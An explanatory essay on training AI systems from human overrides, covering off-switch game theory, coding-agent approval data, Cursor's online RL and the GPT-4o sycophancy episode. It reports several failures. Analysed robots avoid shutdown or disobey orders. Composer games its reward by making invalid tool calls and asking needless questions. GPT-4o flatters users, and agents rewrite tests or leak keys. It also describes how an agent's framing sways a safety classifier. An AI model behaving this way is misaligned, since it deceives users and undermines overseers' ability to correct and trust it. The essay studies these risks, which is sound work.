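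A more confident robot has less reason to wait for the person. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the probability that the person errs. Waiting is therefore better only if e is below about 9.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly reliable estimate of what it should do, unlike the toddler, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

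The paper's own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed error rate, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this model, the person permits an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the good action in the example 27% of the time and wrongly permits the bad one 12% of the time.

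The argument for waiting has limits. Designers could make a robot more willing to accept a veto by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then choose worse actions. A robot that can learn what people want in other ways may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the researcher Ryan Carey's objection that a robot with a wrong model of the person's values or reliability may still resist correction.

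The original game also assumes that the robot has no important private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot should sometimes avoid shutdown under the best strategy, even when the person is perfectly rational, because a veto that is reasonable given what she can see may still be a mistake given what the robot knows. Courts and hospitals are closer to the setting of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), in which the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't.

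### When a robot should disobey

A robot that learns from overrides will eventually estimate which of them were mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that uses a series of orders from a person to estimate what she cares about. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders. The paper proves that a robot acting on the best possible estimate does at least as well on average, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her.

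This holds only if the robot's model includes everything the operator cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot considers only dirt and time, and its owner stops it whenever the baby is asleep. Noise isn't in its model, so it may treat her orders as random mistakes and learn to ignore them. In simulations, robots whose models left out such factors obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually did better than robots that always obeyed.

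Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many factors in a robot's model rather than too few, and that robots should lean towards obedience for now. They also propose a test for missing factors. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one checks whether its model, given only that order, would have led it to the same action. If the model is complete, a simple estimation method should almost always pick the action that was ordered. If the method often picks a different action, the robot keeps obeying.

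In simulations, robots that used this test did better when factors were missing and no worse otherwise. A hospital could adapt this by looking for groups of similar overrides that its model can't explain with any weighting of the recorded facts. Before treating these overrides as mistakes, it should check whether the records leave out something the doctors can see.

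## Coding agents: approvals, interruptions and rejected edits

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, changing code and running commands on a programmer's computer. Like a robot inserting a memory card, it can often check quickly whether its work succeeded, here by running the program's tests. But it also writes explanations and summaries that can affect whether the person supervising it overrides it. Companies already train coding models on users' acceptances and rejections, and some of these models have learned to get more reward without doing better work.

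### What the records contain

Before a risky action, such as deleting a file, the agent may show a permission prompt, which the programmer approves or refuses. She can also interrupt the agent while it works, tell it afterwards that something is wrong, or delete or rewrite its code herself. Most programmers save finished work as *commits*, or stored versions of the code, so the records can also show whether someone later reverted a change.

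*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it). In another 45.7%, they pushed back in a message, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the disagreement. The 45.7% figure is approximate because a language model classified the messages.

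About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits. People deleted most of the rest, but the agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically because the user had told them to start again. In those cases, a log of file changes would show the agent revising its own work, and the user's override would appear only in the chat.

Code that users keep isn't necessarily better. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65% of its output, compared with 56% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. But the vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept more code because it suited them better or because they checked it less. The vulnerabilities make the second explanation more likely, although the kinds of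 project may also have differed.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

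Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step in advance and seldom need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the figures less favourably, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still went uninterrupted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before they became experienced.

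If a programmer turns on automatic approval and the agent takes 50 actions, the log contains 50 accepted actions even though she made no decision about any of them. An interruption is better evidence because somebody was watching and found a reason to act, but that reason may have nothing to do with a mistake. Anthropic had Claude identify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the most common were these.

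| Why the user interrupted | Share | Was the agent's work at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often, but the user may have just supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Probably, though perhaps only its speed |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | No |
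| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

At least 19% of interruptions are therefore not evidence of poor work by the agent. A system that treated a changed requirement as a correction would learn to avoid something the user had just asked for.

On average, fewer corrections seem to accompany better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test in which a simulated user guides different agents through real programming tasks, better agents needed far fewer corrections. But the simulated user pays the same attention to every agent and never tires. Real users may make fewer corrections either because the agent has improved or because they are paying less attention.

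Newer figures suggest that users have a lot to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. For users whom Claude rated as experts in the task, an instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

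The experts' sessions also succeeded about twice as often by the study's strictest measure, so their willingness to delegate was probably not just carelessness. However, Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected it, and success partly by whether the user said the work was good, so both ratings depend on the kind of behaviour that override records contain.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that approving so many prompts leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Hospitals have the same problem with drug alerts.

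The 93% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue on its own, because most of a coding agent's actions are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve just as many. Review times would be better evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether people come to spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.

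Even an attentive programmer may not be able to tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any commands. Approving it doesn't show that the user wanted what those commands did. Public reports can't show how often review fails, because few people report a prompt that worked.

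Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. When agents could inspect the effects of their own commands, they found and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and took less of the user's time. A record of accepted and rejected changes to named files would be more informative than a record of approved commands. The system still has to ask before the agent opens a secret file, since nobody can undo a leak.

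Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by letting a second AI model, a classifier, approve or block risky actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as authorised, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. Naive learning from approvals makes a similar mistake. The test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

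### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained models directly on what its users accept. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

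0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor released a new version to users and collected their responses every 1.5 to 2 hours, so that each version learned from reactions to its own suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. This helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

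A rejection can also be hard to define. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source version of this training, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends longer than that thinking about a difficult suggestion would therefore count as having rejected it.

Acceptance rates favour easy suggestions. Suppose users accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a 200-character function 30% of the time. Each bracket suggested saves less than one keystroke on average, while each function saves 60. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally aimed for the highest acceptance rate for its Copilot assistant, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. During training, however,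 an early version of the new model wrote overly long suggestions padded with comments, and the company added penalties for them. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so users have little reason to delete them, and a count of retained characters could reward them.

Cursor later applied similar training to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they turned users' responses into rewards and could release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The gains are modest, and both measures depend on users noticing problems.

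Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files. The model therefore began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since users couldn't reject code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

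Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model earns more by asking a question, even if the instructions were perfectly clear. A reward of 0 for doing nothing suits the Tab model, because a programmer who sees no suggestion simply keeps typing, but Composer's users have asked it to do something. Both of Composer's tricks relied on missing outcomes, which are also a problem in bail records.

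This also makes an agent's questions harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and took this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but a model trained to avoid rejections might ask more questions on hard tasks for the same reason Composer did.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an automated test, and that each attempted trick "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument works for behaviour that annoys users or shows up in the company's monitoring, but it is much less reassuring about behaviour that users like. Cursor's product page for the model, *Composer*, dates from after the company renamed its editor Grok Build and still lists real user interactions among the sources of reward.

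### Learning from what the user changed

An edit is more informative than a rejection because it shows what the programmer wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from edits. If a model writes y and the user changes it to y′, the system can learn to imitate y′, learn from a preference pair in which y′ is preferred to y, or learn to reduce the amount of editing. Imitation works badly if the user fixed only part of the problem, whereas a preference pair assumes only that y′ is better than y.

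The researchers prove that the best method depends on the users, the data and the model. They therefore train several models and, during use, choose between them based on how much users have had to edit each one's output so far, while still occasionally trying models that have been used little. This combination outperformed the individual methods on two sets of tasks with simulated users.

Their proofs assume that users' edits improve the text on balance:

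q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q is the chance that a user changes one version into the other in situation x, and π* is the probability that an ideal model would write each version. The assumption requires that if the ideal model is three times as likely to write y′ as y, users change y into y′ three times as often as the reverse. Programmers who habitually delete checks for invalid input to reduce clutter would violate it.

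Another problem with the cost measure is that an unedited response has zero cost, so code the programmer never reads gets a perfect score. The experiments measured cost by how much text the user changed, so fixing a security hole by changing one character would count for far less than renaming a variable throughout a file.

Real edits are often uninformative. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, studied 53,600 edits by 1,141 programmers to code suggestions they had already accepted. Programmers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. They tended either to keep a suggestion almost intact or to remove it completely, and a removal shows that something was wrong but not what. A system trained only on whether programmers accepted a suggestion would have counted even the abandoned ones as successes.

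Liang and colleagues also trained six small models to predict the final code from the suggestion and the programmer's first edit. They tested the models on 15 invented problems, scoring each prediction's similarity to the right answer from 0 to 1. Training on real edits raised the score by 0.32 for changes such as renaming variables and 0.30 for quality improvements, but only 0.07 for changes to what the code does, which made up 56% of the real edits. Fifteen problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the models seem to have learned programmers' style much more easily than their intentions. Larger commercial models were better at inferring intentions without this training, though they often undid the programmer's own edit.

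Some training data contain no rejections. *AgentPack* (2025) gathers 1.8 million code changes that people made with agents and added to public projects. Each change passed some human filter, but the dataset can't show whether anyone read the code. GitHub also notes, from its own work on edit suggestions, that training a model to imitate good edits doesn't explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad.

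### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The best-documented case of user approval making a model worse involves a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment is that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It doesn't blame the ratings alone, since the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI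 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and a small number of trial users seemed to like the new model. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly repeated the judgement that had shaped the training, and none of the automated tests checked for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' objections were few and vague, but they were better evidence than the much larger number of approvals.

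### The reward for not being overridden

An agent rewarded for avoiding overrides can avoid them by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a programmer reviews 100 changes from the current agent and 100 from each of two versions that further training might produce.

| Agent | Faulty changes | Faulty changes rejected | Good changes rejected | Total rejected | Faulty changes accepted |
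|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Writes more convincing summaries | 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

Training that penalises rejections favours the third agent, even though that agent leaves more than three times as many faults in the code as the second. If confident summaries happen to get more approvals, training will make them more common, even if nobody intends this and the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

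Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a cycle. A tired reviewer approves quickly, the system learns to produce work that is easy to approve, and the reviewer then pays even less attention. They present this as a risk and have not measured it in a working product. Anthropic's classifier provides some indirect evidence that persuasion matters. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. When the company tried including both, the classifier became worse at catching unauthorised actions. Anthropic thinks longer transcripts are harder to read and the agent's framing can influence the decision.

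The robots trained with RLIF were also rewarded for avoiding human takeovers, and they improved. But a robot arm can't write its operator a reassuring summary to avoid a takeover, and the RLIF paper measured the robots' success at the task itself.

### Checks that don't rely on the reviewer's approval

Tests are the quickest check, because a computer can run them after every change. They cover only what someone thought to test, so a program can pass them all and still contain a security hole or solve the wrong problem. An agent may also change the tests. Zhong and colleagues' reports include agents that rewrote a test's expected result instead of repairing the program. An agent rewarded for passing tests still has an incentive to cheat. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to rebuild features deleted from real programs, using tests to judge its success, and reports that this led to unexpected tricks.

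Later reverts and bug reports can reveal problems that both the tests and the reviewer missed. But they arrive late, and a team may remove good code because its plans have changed. In Zhong and colleagues' reports where it was known whether the user noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% never did, mostly because the agent had silently leaked passwords or keys. A low rate of reverts may also mean that nobody has looked at the code since. Many companies that train agents can't follow the code long enough to see whether it is reverted or causes bugs, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether people use what Claude Code writes.

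A blind review of a random sample avoids some of these problems. Experienced programmers examine the changes without seeing the agent's explanation or knowing whether the user approved, so a persuasive summary can't influence them. The sample must include changes approved by users and changes approved automatically, because unnoticed mistakes would be among them. But the reviewers may not know what the user wanted, and could mark a change as wrong when it followed a spoken request. Random samples also often miss rare, dangerous changes. If one change in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a company would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

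Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This measures the reviewer's attention directly, so a company could give much more weight to her approvals if she catches 9 of 10 planted errors than if she catches 2. The result applies only to the kinds of error the company planted, though, and a reviewer may get good at spotting those. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff.
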